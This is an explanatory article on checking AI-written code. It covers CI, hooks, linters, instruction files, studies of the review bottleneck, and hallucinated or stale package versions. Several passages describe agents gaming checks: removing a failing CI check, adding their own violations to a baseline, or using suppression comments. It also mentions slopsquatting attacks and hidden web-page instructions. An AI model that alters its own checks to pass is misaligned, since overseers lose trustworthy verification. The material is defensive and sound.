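# Automated Checks and Model Review for AI-Written Code

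## How AI-written code reaches a shared codebase, and where it can be checked

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it read files, edit them and run commands until it finishes a task. Software teams now use coding agents for much of their programming. The code goes into a shared codebase, the files from which a team builds its product, and a mistake there affects every colleague who builds on it and eventually the users. Teams therefore check proposed changes before adding them to the codebase. Some checks are ordinary programs, such as test suites. Others need a reviewer to read the code, who used to be a colleague and is now often a second language model.

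Code usually enters a shared codebase through a pull request (some systems call it a merge request), a proposed change shown line by line against the existing code that waits for checks before anyone merges it. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, introduced the pull request in 2008, before coding agents existed. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the merge button stayed inactive until at least one other developer had approved. Agents now use pull requests too. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely projects on GitHub have adopted coding agents, describes how a developer can assign an agent an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), much as one would assign it to a colleague. Some agents then deliver their work as a pull request made up of one or more commits, which are saved steps in the code's history.

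### The path of one change

Suppose a team runs a booking website, and a developer asks an agent to add a button that downloads the month's bookings as a spreadsheet. The site has no code for writing spreadsheet files, so the change also needs a new package, which is published code that other projects can install.

The developer types the request into a harness, the program that runs the model in its loop and passes the model's requests to the computer. The harness adds a description of the available tools and, usually, a file of the team's standing instructions, such as a rule that every new feature needs a test. There is no code to check yet, so the team can influence what the model writes only through how it words the request and the instructions.

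A language model produces only text. To open a file, it writes a structured request called a tool call. The harness carries out the request and returns the file's contents to the model as text. The agent reads the bookings page this way, finds where the other buttons are, and requests an edit. Every such edit passes through the harness, so the harness is the earliest point at which a program can inspect the new code. Some harnesses let a team attach a command, called a hook, that can refuse the edit.

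Next the agent installs the package, which changes two files, the manifest and the lockfile. The manifest lists the packages the project needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions, such as 2.1.0 up to but not including 3.0.0. The installer picks a release within that range, downloads it from a public registry and records the exact version, say 2.4.3, in the lockfile. It also records the exact version of every package the new one depends on, so one new line in the manifest can add dozens of packages to the lockfile and a lot of third-party code to the product. At this point a program can check whether a package of that name exists and whether the declared range includes a recent release.

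The agent then runs the project's tests on the developer's machine. A test calls the code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. If the export has the wrong dates, a test may fail, in which case the harness passes the error message to the model, and the model edits the code and tries again. This loop can repeat many times without anyone watching. It can also include linters, which are programs that look for style errors and common mistakes. Passing the tests locally helps the agent but gives other people only weak evidence that the code works, because the agent may have run only some of the tests or rewritten one that failed, and the developer's machine may hold files that exist nowhere else.

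When the agent opens a pull request, the team can see the whole change for the first time: the edited page, the new test, the manifest and the lockfile. The change can be large. In one example that *Agentic Much?* cites, a user asked GitHub's Copilot agent for a feature, and the work took three follow-up requests and eight commits, adding 350 lines and removing 15. A colleague or a separate model instance can review the pull request and comment on it. Either can check for problems that no test covers, such as an export function that duplicates an existing one, or customers' phone numbers that shouldn't be in the spreadsheet.

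Opening the pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests every proposed change. CI typically installs the versions in the lockfile on a clean machine, builds the site and runs the tests, so its result does not depend on what the agent reported about its own work. Teams add other checks to the run, and GitHub recommends dependency checks, security analysis and a scan for leaked passwords and keys alongside tests and linters. Many teams also measure coverage, the share of code lines or branches that the tests run.

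The merge gate, which comes last, is a condition that the hosting service enforces before anyone can merge the pull request. For example, it may require that CI passes and that one person other than the author approves. Once the condition is met, a person or an automatic rule merges the change, and the next copy of the codebase that each developer downloads contains the export button and the spreadsheet package. If someone finds a defect later, the team has to write a fix or a revert (a second change that undoes the first).

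### Instructions, deterministic checks and judgements

If the team wants to keep outdated packages out of its website, it could say so in the agent's standing instructions, run a program in CI that compares the manifest with the registry, or ask a second model to read each pull request and object to poor package choices. People tend to call all of these "rules" or "guardrails", although they work quite differently.

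An instruction is text in the model's input that makes some outputs more likely. It is not strictly a check, because nothing compares the code with it afterwards. If a model followed the rule about packages 95 times in 100, the team would get five outdated packages and no warning about them.

A deterministic check is an ordinary program that gives the same answer for the same input. The team can read the program and know in advance what it will reject, and a persuasive description of the pull request does not change the result. However, somebody must first turn the question into a program, which is easy for "Does the declared range admit the latest stable release?" but hard for "Is this package far too large for one button?" A deterministic check can also be wrong, since a suite of weak tests will pass the same bad code every time. The input includes everything the program consults, so a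 check that queries the registry can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, with no change to the project, because the package's maintainers published a new version overnight.

A model can address the question about the oversized package, and many others that nobody thought to write down. But two runs on the same change can produce different verdicts, and the model can miss a real defect or report one that does not exist. GitHub, which sells a model reviewer, advises teams to keep their existing automated checks and finish them before human review begins. Among developers it interviewed, those who ran a model review before opening a pull request cut the later back-and-forth by roughly a third.

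An advisory check reports a problem but still allows the merge, while a blocking check holds the change until the problem is gone. Both programs and models can be used in either way.

| | Advisory | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | CI posts the coverage figure as a comment | Nobody can merge while a test fails |
| Model's judgement | A reviewing model leaves comments that the author may ignore | Nobody can merge until the reviewing model approves |

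The table has no row for instructions because they return no result that a gate could act on. A team can make a model's judgement blocking with just a short program that reads the verdict and marks the pull request as passed or failed. The block is then as firm as any other, but the judgement is no more certain than before. A false objection in a comment wastes a minute of someone's time, whereas at a merge gate it stops a sound change and may lead the agent to rewrite correct code until the objection disappears. A block also holds only where the agent cannot alter it. An agent with permission to edit the CI configuration could remove a check in the same change that fails it.

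### Why reading became the bottleneck

Code review used to keep pace with code writing without anyone planning it. Senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it, as the software engineer Addy Osmani observes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), and colleagues learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's changes. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph, but people read no faster than before.

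*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) whose current version dates from August, provides the broadest measurement of the effects of coding agents. It uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted agents at different times, the study could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. Agents raised the lines of code that firms added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of tasks that firms completed and deployed showed no statistically significant rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

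Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to the summary in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the proportion of employees doing reviews by 14%. The share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled, the Argentine news site Infobae reports in *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). This increase suggests that the longer wait is partly due to the quality of the code, and not only to a longer queue. The findings depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. In defense of it, Chen and Stratton argue that firms take very different lengths of time to buy software, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with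 their growth.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that much of the gain from AI is lost at later stages done by humans. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that cheaper AI-written code replaces little of the human work that follows. If AI effort becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 0.25%.

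*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares agents' pull requests with human ones and finds statistically significant but negligible differences in time to merge and number of comments. This could fit with the Harvard result, because if agents lengthen a shared queue, human pull requests also wait longer and the two groups look similar. But in a study of one company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) finds that pull requests labelled "AI-created" took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size.

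Human review fell behind at that company, a mid-sized maker of business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically after AI review.

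Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests over the same months. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but reverts are a crude measure because they don't capture defects that nobody has noticed yet, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

The company was further along than most. By March 2026, according to Infobae, 80% of the firms in the Harvard data used some form of AI review, but AI was involved in only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23% of the review comments. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) gives more recent figures from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain from findings that human reviewers cannot keep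 up. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before the merge. How much this review achieves is less clear, since only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail. Only 14% reported clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisations have guidelines but apply them inconsistently, and 42% said each team decides for itself.

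## Coding guidelines as text and as enforced rules

A coding guideline is a requirement on how a team writes its code, beyond the requirement that the code works. Two versions of the booking site's export button can produce the same spreadsheet while only one meets the team's guidelines. To be usable, a guideline needs a scope (the files or actions it covers) and a condition that each change either meets or breaks. For example, "Files in the interface folder must not import database code" specifies which files it covers and what they must not do. Two reviewers could disagree about every change under a guideline like "Write clean code", because it has no scope or condition.

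### What a program can decide

A program can check some guidelines correctly every time. These include rules about formatting, types, forbidden imports and the boundaries between layers (such as interface, business logic and database), because whether code follows them depends only on its text.

Other guidelines concern qualities that a program can only approximate with a number. Teams often check "keep functions simple" by measuring cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. This is usually one more than the number of points where the code branches. A team might reject any function that scores above 10. But a function that translates twelve country codes, with a branch for each, exceeds that limit and is still easy to read. An agent can also get a tangled function under the limit by splitting it into pieces that make no sense on their own. Similarly, duplication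 detectors find copied text well but often miss two functions that do the same job with different code.

The remaining guidelines need judgement. Whether a name is clear, or whether three similar functions should become one, depends on what the code is for and how the team expects it to change.

It is hard to say how many guidelines a program could check without a model. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, built a tool that turns instruction text into checks. For 12 well-known Python projects it produced 788 checks, of which only 93 needed a model's judgement. This probably overstates how much can be automated, because a model had written the instruction texts from the projects' contributor guides, linter settings and CI files, so programs already enforced some of the rules. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from files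 that public projects actually use. They classed at most 44% as explicit, actionable and checkable from the code that the agent leaves behind, and the share was 28% in the sample they checked by hand. "Run the linter", for example, is clear, but the finished code does not show whether the agent ran it, so a program can check that rule only by watching the agent's commands as they happen.

### Instruction files and whether agents follow them

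Teams usually start by putting their guidelines in an instruction file, which the harness gives the model as standing instructions. The file is usually named AGENTS.md, which many tools read, or CLAUDE.md, which is for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found a median length of 818 words per project. About half of the projects had a rule on verifying work before declaring it done, and about half had one on writing tests.

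*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how Claude Code inserts the instruction file at the start of a session, in a message right after the system prompt, preceded by an order to follow it exactly. Even so, the task, the code the agent has read and the habits the model acquired in training can weaken the file's influence.

Sometimes a rule never reaches the model because the harness does not load the file that contains it. Many open-source projects keep their rules on AI contributions in a separate policy document. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents opened that document in only 12 of 347 runs. None of them obeyed a rule that required declining the work or handing it to a person, although the samples were small (zero in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%). Quoting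 the rule to the agents increased disclosure of AI use, which rose to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they still never handed the work to a person.

A rule can also conflict with what a model does by default. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models realistic coding tasks and scored 256 rules one at a time. It also ran tasks with the rule withheld to find out what models do unprompted. Overall, the models followed between 72% and 86% of the applicable rules, but every model did worse on rules that opposed the usual default, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. The exact levels are uncertain because a judging model took part in 87% of the verdicts and a different judge often disagreed with it. The gap also appeared in verdicts from ordinary programs, where it averaged 13 points. The gap matters for teams because they have little reason to write down a rule that matches the default.

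Compliance can fade during a session too. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function with a certain marker comment, which it never did without the instruction. Over 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither the length of the configuration file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it detectably affected compliance, which was between 60% and 68% at every length. However, the odds that a function carried the marker fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote in a session. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and its shape varied a lot by task, so it needs to be replicated.

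Voria and colleagues provide the best evidence from ordinary work. They had a model write a small checking script for each instruction and ran the scripts on 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 public projects. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions that applied to at least one commit, but agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none. Part of this split arises because half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, but it remained among instructions that applied to at least five. Only 71% of the 94 scripts they inspected correctly implemented their instruction, and the errors could make the average too high or too low. Still, if agents reliably obey some rules and almost never obey others, a team can't infer much about whether an agent will follow one rule from seeing it follow several others.

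### Whether the files help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents real programming tasks with and without an instruction file, and counted a task as solved if the tests passed. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and model-generated files lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files did raise costs by 20% or more, because the agents ran more tests and read more files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness, but its experiment was smaller, with three Python projects, and could not rule out effects below 10 to 15 points. The evidence on cost is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared the same tasks with and without a file and associated the file with 28.6%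 less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens, according to Voria and colleagues.

These results are weaker evidence about guidelines than they may seem, because most guidelines aren't meant to help code pass tests. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents did respond to the instruction file, using the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. An instruction file therefore seems a reasonable way to tell an agent about an unusual convention, but a poor way to ensure that the agent follows it.

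### Programs that enforce a guideline

Four kinds of program enforce most of the guidelines that a machine can check. A formatter rewrites code into a fixed layout, so neither people nor agents need to remember the layout rules. A linter reports whatever its rules forbid, such as an unused variable or a banned import. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression can produce and reports mismatches, for example when a function expects a date but receives a customer's name. A structural test checks how the code is organised. It typically uses the project's imports to build a graph of which module depends on which, and fails if a dependency points the wrong way or if dependencies form a cycle.

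All four can run in CI, but by then the agent may have built a lot of code on top of the mistake. A hook can run them earlier. Suppose the agent wants the export button to read bookings straight from the database, which the team forbids:

1. The model writes a tool call to save a new version of the button's file, with a line that imports the database client.
2. Before saving anything, the harness starts the hook and passes it the proposed call.
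3. The hook runs the linter on the proposed text, finds the import, prints a message and ends with an exit status, the number that a program returns when it finishes. In Claude Code, status 2 blocks the call.
4. The harness leaves the file as it was and gives the model the hook's message in place of the usual result.
5. The model writes a corrected call. The hook checks this one too, so a retry that ignores the message also fails.

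*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) uses hooks to check package versions. A hook covers only the tool calls it is attached to, so an agent that is blocked from saving a file with the editing tool may still be able to write it with a shell command. Teams therefore need the same rule in CI too.

### Why the wording of the message matters

At step 5 the model has little to go on except the message. Another study, *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026), measured how much the wording of errors can matter. Xu and Wu made a tool call fail for five OpenAI models that could act only through a fixed set of tools, then continued from the same point with different error texts. After a rate limit (a temporary refusal because of too many requests), the text "Wait before retrying." led to recovery in 6% of runs. Naming the call to repeat raised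 this to 88%. When a login had expired, a message recommending a terminal command, which these agents could not run, led to recovery in 45% of runs, compared with 82% when the message stated the cause and recommended nothing. Naming the login tool gave 84%.

The wording of the error message made almost no difference when the fault was visible in the agent's own call, such as a missing field. A forbidden import is an intermediate case because the agent can see the offending line in its own code but not where the query should go. The message should include that location. The experiment did not cover linters, but Xu and Wu cite earlier work in which coding agents repaired fewer type errors when detail was removed from the error messages.

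Sharma tested the whole loop in the ContextCov study on 300 bug-fixing tasks. An agent that had only the instruction file finished 67.0% of tasks with no violations. This rose to 88.3% with executable checks and up to five rounds of feedback, but fell to 50.3% when a second model criticised the changes instead. The comparison is biased towards the executable checks, because the same checks supplied both the feedback and the score. The benchmark's own tests are a fairer measure of the agent's work. According to them, it fixed 57.3% of the bugs with the executable checks and 53.0% with the file alone.

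### From a sentence to a linter rule

Take the guideline "the interface layer must not query the database directly". Before anyone can write a rule, the team has to decide what the words mean in its own codebase. Say the interface layer is everything in the folder `src/ui`, the database code is in `src/db`, and the permitted route runs through `src/services`. "Query directly" then becomes "import from `src/db`, or import the package that talks to the database". The rule is short:

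```
for each file in src/ui:
    for each import in the file:
        target = the file or package the import leads to
        if target is in src/db, or is the database package:
            report the line with the message below
```

For the export button, it would print something like this:

```
src/ui/ExportButton.ts, line 4: imports src/db/client.
Interface code must not query the database.
Fix: call a function in src/services/bookings.ts.
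If none returns the data you need, add one there.
```

The message gives the location, the rule and a step the agent can carry out with its tools. Without the last line, an agent that finds no suitable function might move the query to another folder just to satisfy the rule.

The rule misses some violations of the guideline and flags some code that follows it. If a helper in `src/utils` imports the database client and the button imports the helper, no import in `src/ui` breaks the rule. A structural test that follows whole chains of imports would catch this, but it must ignore chains that pass through `src/services`, which are permitted. The rule also flags a file that imports only the definition of a booking from `src/db` and never runs a query, which the guideline allows. The team can allow such imports or move the definitions elsewhere. It also makes sense to test the rule on one file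 that should pass and one that should fail, since a rule with a mistyped folder name never reports anything.

### Old code and suppression comments

Suppose 40 old files break the new rule. If the rule blocks merges at once, nobody can merge anything until someone has fixed all 40. If it only warns, a new violation is easy to miss among the old ones.

A baseline lets a team enforce a rule on code that already violates it. The team runs the rule once and saves the existing violations in a list, and CI then fails on any violation that is not on the list. CI also rejects any change that adds an entry, so the list can only shrink. It fails when an entry no longer matches a violation, so whoever fixes a violation must also delete its entry. CI has to use the list in the shared codebase, not the copy in the pull request, because an agent could otherwise add its own violation to the list (a later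 section deals with agents that alter their own checks).

The list is worth reading before it is saved. Sharma's checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code of the 12 projects, and human annotators confirmed about 83% of a sample of 384. At that rate, roughly one entry in six would be a false positive.

Old violations matter more when agents write the code, because agents can copy the violations in the 40 old files into new code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex copies patterns already in a codebase, even poor ones.

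Most linters accept suppression comments, which turn off a rule for one line or a whole file. These are legitimate because almost every rule has exceptions that its author did not foresee. But when a linter error is all that blocks an agent, a suppression comment is also the easiest way to clear it. To limit misuse, a team can require a written reason in each comment, or count existing suppressions in the baseline so that new ones fail the check.

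A comment that disables a linter may also exempt a file from model review. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's system, in which several models review each change. To save effort, the system skips generated files, which it recognises by markers in the first few lines. One of these markers is the comment that disables the linter ESLint, so an ordinary file that starts with this comment would presumably escape both the linter and the reviewing models, unless it is a database migration.

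### Instruction files that go out of date

When an enforced rule no longer fits the codebase, somebody notices because it soon blocks a sound change, but an outdated line in an instruction file causes no error. In their study of stale files, Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company codebases in which nobody had modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them. Large projects have the problem too. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

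Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which a stale instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

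This is much higher than the 59.8% in real commits, probably because each of these rules covered a choice the agent had to make to complete the task. Xu and Wu attribute the result to training. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of the agent, and existing code reaches the model only as tool output. Consistent with this explanation, the share of choices that followed existing code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% when they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file giving that code precedence over documentation. But the same sentence would do harm if a team had just adopted the database rule and 40 old files still broke it, because it would favor the old code over the new rule. A linter rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on which source the model follows.

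To keep its AGENTS.md files current, Cloudflare has a model reviewer check whether each change calls for an update. The reviewer treats a new package manager, test framework or build tool as highly material, a major dependency upgrade or a new linting rule as worth considering, and a bug fix as no reason for an update. It also flags files of more than 200 lines and filler such as "write clean code". Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, it produced 6,878 findings, 18 of them critical.

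A separate model reviewer compares changes with Cloudflare's internal engineering rules, and it can apply rules that no linter could express. In the same month it reported 9,654 findings: 224 critical, 4,411 warnings and 5,019 suggestions. Cloudflare does not say how many of these were correct, so the counts do not measure the reviewer's accuracy.

### A product written under enforced rules

Lopopolo's account of the OpenAI project describes a team that depended almost entirely on enforced rules. The team started with an empty codebase in late August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests and the CI configuration, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The number of engineers directing the work grew from three to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

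The team first tried one large AGENTS.md file. According to Lopopolo, it crowded out the task, went stale quickly and was hard to check by machine. McMillan's experiment found no harm from length, but it tested a single simple rule among filler text, so it is weak evidence about a long file of competing rules. The team replaced the file with one of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents. Linters and CI jobs check that these documents are current and properly linked, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

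Each part of the product has six layers, in the order types, config, repo, service, runtime and UI, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Custom linters, which Codex also wrote, and structural tests enforce this, so the architecture does not rely on the documents. Other linters check naming, logging and file size. The engineers put repair instructions into the error messages, and when a written guideline is not enough, they turn it into code.

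The engineers still needed judgement alongside enforced rules. They used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", until they wrote down their principles and had agents scan for deviations and propose repairs. The team has few checks that can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that corrections take little effort when agents produce changes faster than people can attend to them, but thinks the same policy would be irresponsible for a slower team.

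The project shows that the approach is workable, but not how much the rules contributed, because nobody built the same product without the linters for comparison. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Codex. Lopopolo does not yet know whether the architecture of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

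## Package names and versions that models recall wrongly

A rule about packages depends on a public registry that changes every day, while the rule about database imports depends only on files in the codebase. When the agent adds a spreadsheet package to the booking site, it must write the package's name and usually a version. Unless it looks them up, it relies on what the model learned in training.

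### Why remembered versions are old

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so the model has no information about later releases unless its input includes it. For a model with a May 2025 cutoff used in December 2026, the gap is 19 months of releases.

But the cutoff alone does not explain how old the versions are. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions and asked them to put a version number next to every package the code imported. Each model's median version was released 9 to 31 months before that model's cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, had both the most recent cutoff (January 2026) and the largest gap, with a median version from June 2023.

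Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to frequency. A release that has been out for three years appears in far more tutorials, forum answers and manifests than one from last month, so it appears more often in the training data. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of different library versions, supports the premise. It counted the exact versions in real Python manifests and found them spread over nearly the whole release history, with many several years old. The models' choices also cluster on a few popular releases. For requests, a widely used Python package with more than 50 published versions, 75% of the answers were 2.31.0. The frequency explanation fits these findings, but none of these studies tested it by changing the training data.

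When Wang and colleagues told models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, the share of tasks with a vulnerable version fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for some models it rose. Giving the models a suitable version for each package cut that share from 37–56% to 11–28%. So the models could use a better version when given one, but could not recall it from memory.

### Stale versions and packages that do not exist

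A stale version is a real release that is no longer the latest. For example, version 1.26.4 of numpy, a Python package for numerical work, is out of date but still installs without errors. A hallucinated package is one whose name does not exist in the registry.

Models also invent version numbers for real packages. In the same experiment, about 11% of the version numbers matched no published release. For example, several models wrote version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, but that package's real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* studied about 37,000 recommendations for upgrading packages. Earlier models invented the version in roughly one in four recommendations, and the best newer models did so in one in 16. But newer models also recommended "no change" for around a third of packages, about twice as often as earlier models.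 In some of these cases, the installed version was released so close to the model's cutoff that the training data couldn't show whether a newer one existed. Sonatype sells dependency data, so it benefits from the conclusion that models need it.

Finally, a model can name a real package that is unrelated to the task. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a request for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files, which a model may answer with `tabula`. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

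| Error | Example | What happens on installation |
|---|---|---|
| Stale version | numpy 1.26.4 when 2.5.4 is the latest | It installs without a warning |
| Invented version | opencv-python 4.8.0 | It fails |
| Hallucinated package | numpyfast | It fails, unless somebody has registered the name |
| Wrong real package | `tabula` for `tabula-py` | It installs without a warning |

A coding agent can more easily fix errors that make an installation fail, because it sees the error message and can try something else. It gets no such message when it installs a stale version.

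### How often models invent package names

An attacker can register a package name that models hallucinate and publish malicious code under it. A developer or agent that later installs the package runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, and it works best when models invent the same names repeatedly.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of wrongly recalled package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. For each sample, they collected the install commands and asked the model that wrote it to list the packages the code needed. They compared these names with complete lists from PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and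 JavaScript.

Spracklen and colleagues found that 19.7% of the 2.23 million packages that models named did not exist. These nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models, all of them versions of OpenAI's GPT, and 21.7% for open models. The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. An attacker can therefore run the same prompt several times to find names that a model invents consistently.

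Package names that models invent can spread across repositories. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes `react-codeshift`, a name that a model apparently made up by combining two real package names, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name appeared in AI-written instructions for agents, and copies of those instructions spread to 237 GitHub repositories. A security researcher registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, and the package was then downloaded.

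The 2024 rates come from 16 models that are all long out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist, which is about the same as the rate for commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, far below the 2024 average for open models.

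A small rise or fall in these figures may not reflect a real change, because the rate depends a lot on how researchers count. Python code imports modules such as `os` and `json`, which come with the language and are not in any registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that counting these as hallucinations can inflate a Python rate by up to 9.4 points. An import name can also differ from the package's name. For example, code that imports `PIL` needs the package `pillow`. Churilov counted many such imports as errors in earlier versions of the study. After he removed them and checked the remaining names against the live registries, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

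Churilov's models also answered in a single response, without tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, so fewer invented names should remain in its finished code, although none of these studies measured how many. Agents also have fewer chances to make these mistakes than the prompts suggest, because they rarely add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a new one. When agents did add a dependency, they specified a version 75% of the time.

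The remaining danger is a name that somebody has already registered. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so one malicious package could reach users of several AI companies' models. Somebody had registered 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names about six months later, and at least one of these packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

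### Defences inside the model

Djire and colleagues tested seven ways of making models invent fewer packages, on eight small open models and four programming languages. Retrieval, which searches the registry for packages related to the task and adds the results to the prompt, reduced the average rate of invented packages the most, from 29.7% to 18.1%. It lowered the rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but raised it for seven of the eight models in JavaScript. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered the average to 25.6%, as did making it always choose the most probable next word fragment.

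The defences looked weaker when the prompt asked for a package that did not exist. The models' rates for these prompts ranged from 46.6% to 92.5% with no defence. Retrieval or self-criticism gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but that rate was often still above 50%.

These models have 1 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that teams use as coding agents, so the rates do not apply to those larger models. The methods probably have the same limitation there, because each only makes an invented name less likely. The model still produces the final answer, and no program checks it against the registry.

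### How YUL checks a declaration

YUL, the hook by Sharma and colleagues, makes that comparison whenever an agent declares a package. It also checks the version, and treats a declaration as stale if it excludes the latest stable release in the registry. If the latest stable release of requests is 2.34.2, then `requests==2.31.0` is stale, but `requests>=2.31.0` is not.

Teams already use bots such as Dependabot to find outdated packages and propose updates. But a bot sees a package only after someone has pushed it to the repository. By then the agent has installed the old version, run it and written code that relies on it. YUL acts before the declaration reaches the disk. Sharma and colleagues explain it with a Python project in six steps:

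1. A developer gives the agent a task. The agent decides that it needs some packages and prepares a manifest with three of them: numpy at exactly 1.26.4, pandas (for data tables) at any version below 3, and something called numpyfast.
2. YUL intercepts the write and extracts the three declarations.
3. It looks up each package on PyPI. The latest numpy is 2.5.4, the latest pandas is 3.0.6, and there is no numpyfast.
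4. It blocks the write and sends the agent a message listing the problems.
5. The agent tries again with a corrected manifest, which YUL checks in the same way.
6. When every declaration passes, YUL lets the harness save the file.

Each line of this manifest breaks a different rule. YUL blocks an exact version that is older than the latest release, and for numpy it tells the agent to use 2.5.4. It blocks a range that excludes the latest release, and for pandas it proposes `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`. It blocks a package that is not in the registry, but has no correction to offer for numpyfast, so it asks the agent to choose a real package. Everything else passes, including `numpy==2.5.4` and `pandas>=2`. (Both corrections move the project to a new major version, which may break existing code; the next section takes up whether the latest release is the right one to demand.)

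An agent can also add a package with a command, and YUL checks any version the command specifies. It allows `npm install react` because a command without a version fetches the latest release anyway. Such a command would apparently also be allowed if the package name were invented, but this does little harm because the installation fails if the package does not exist.

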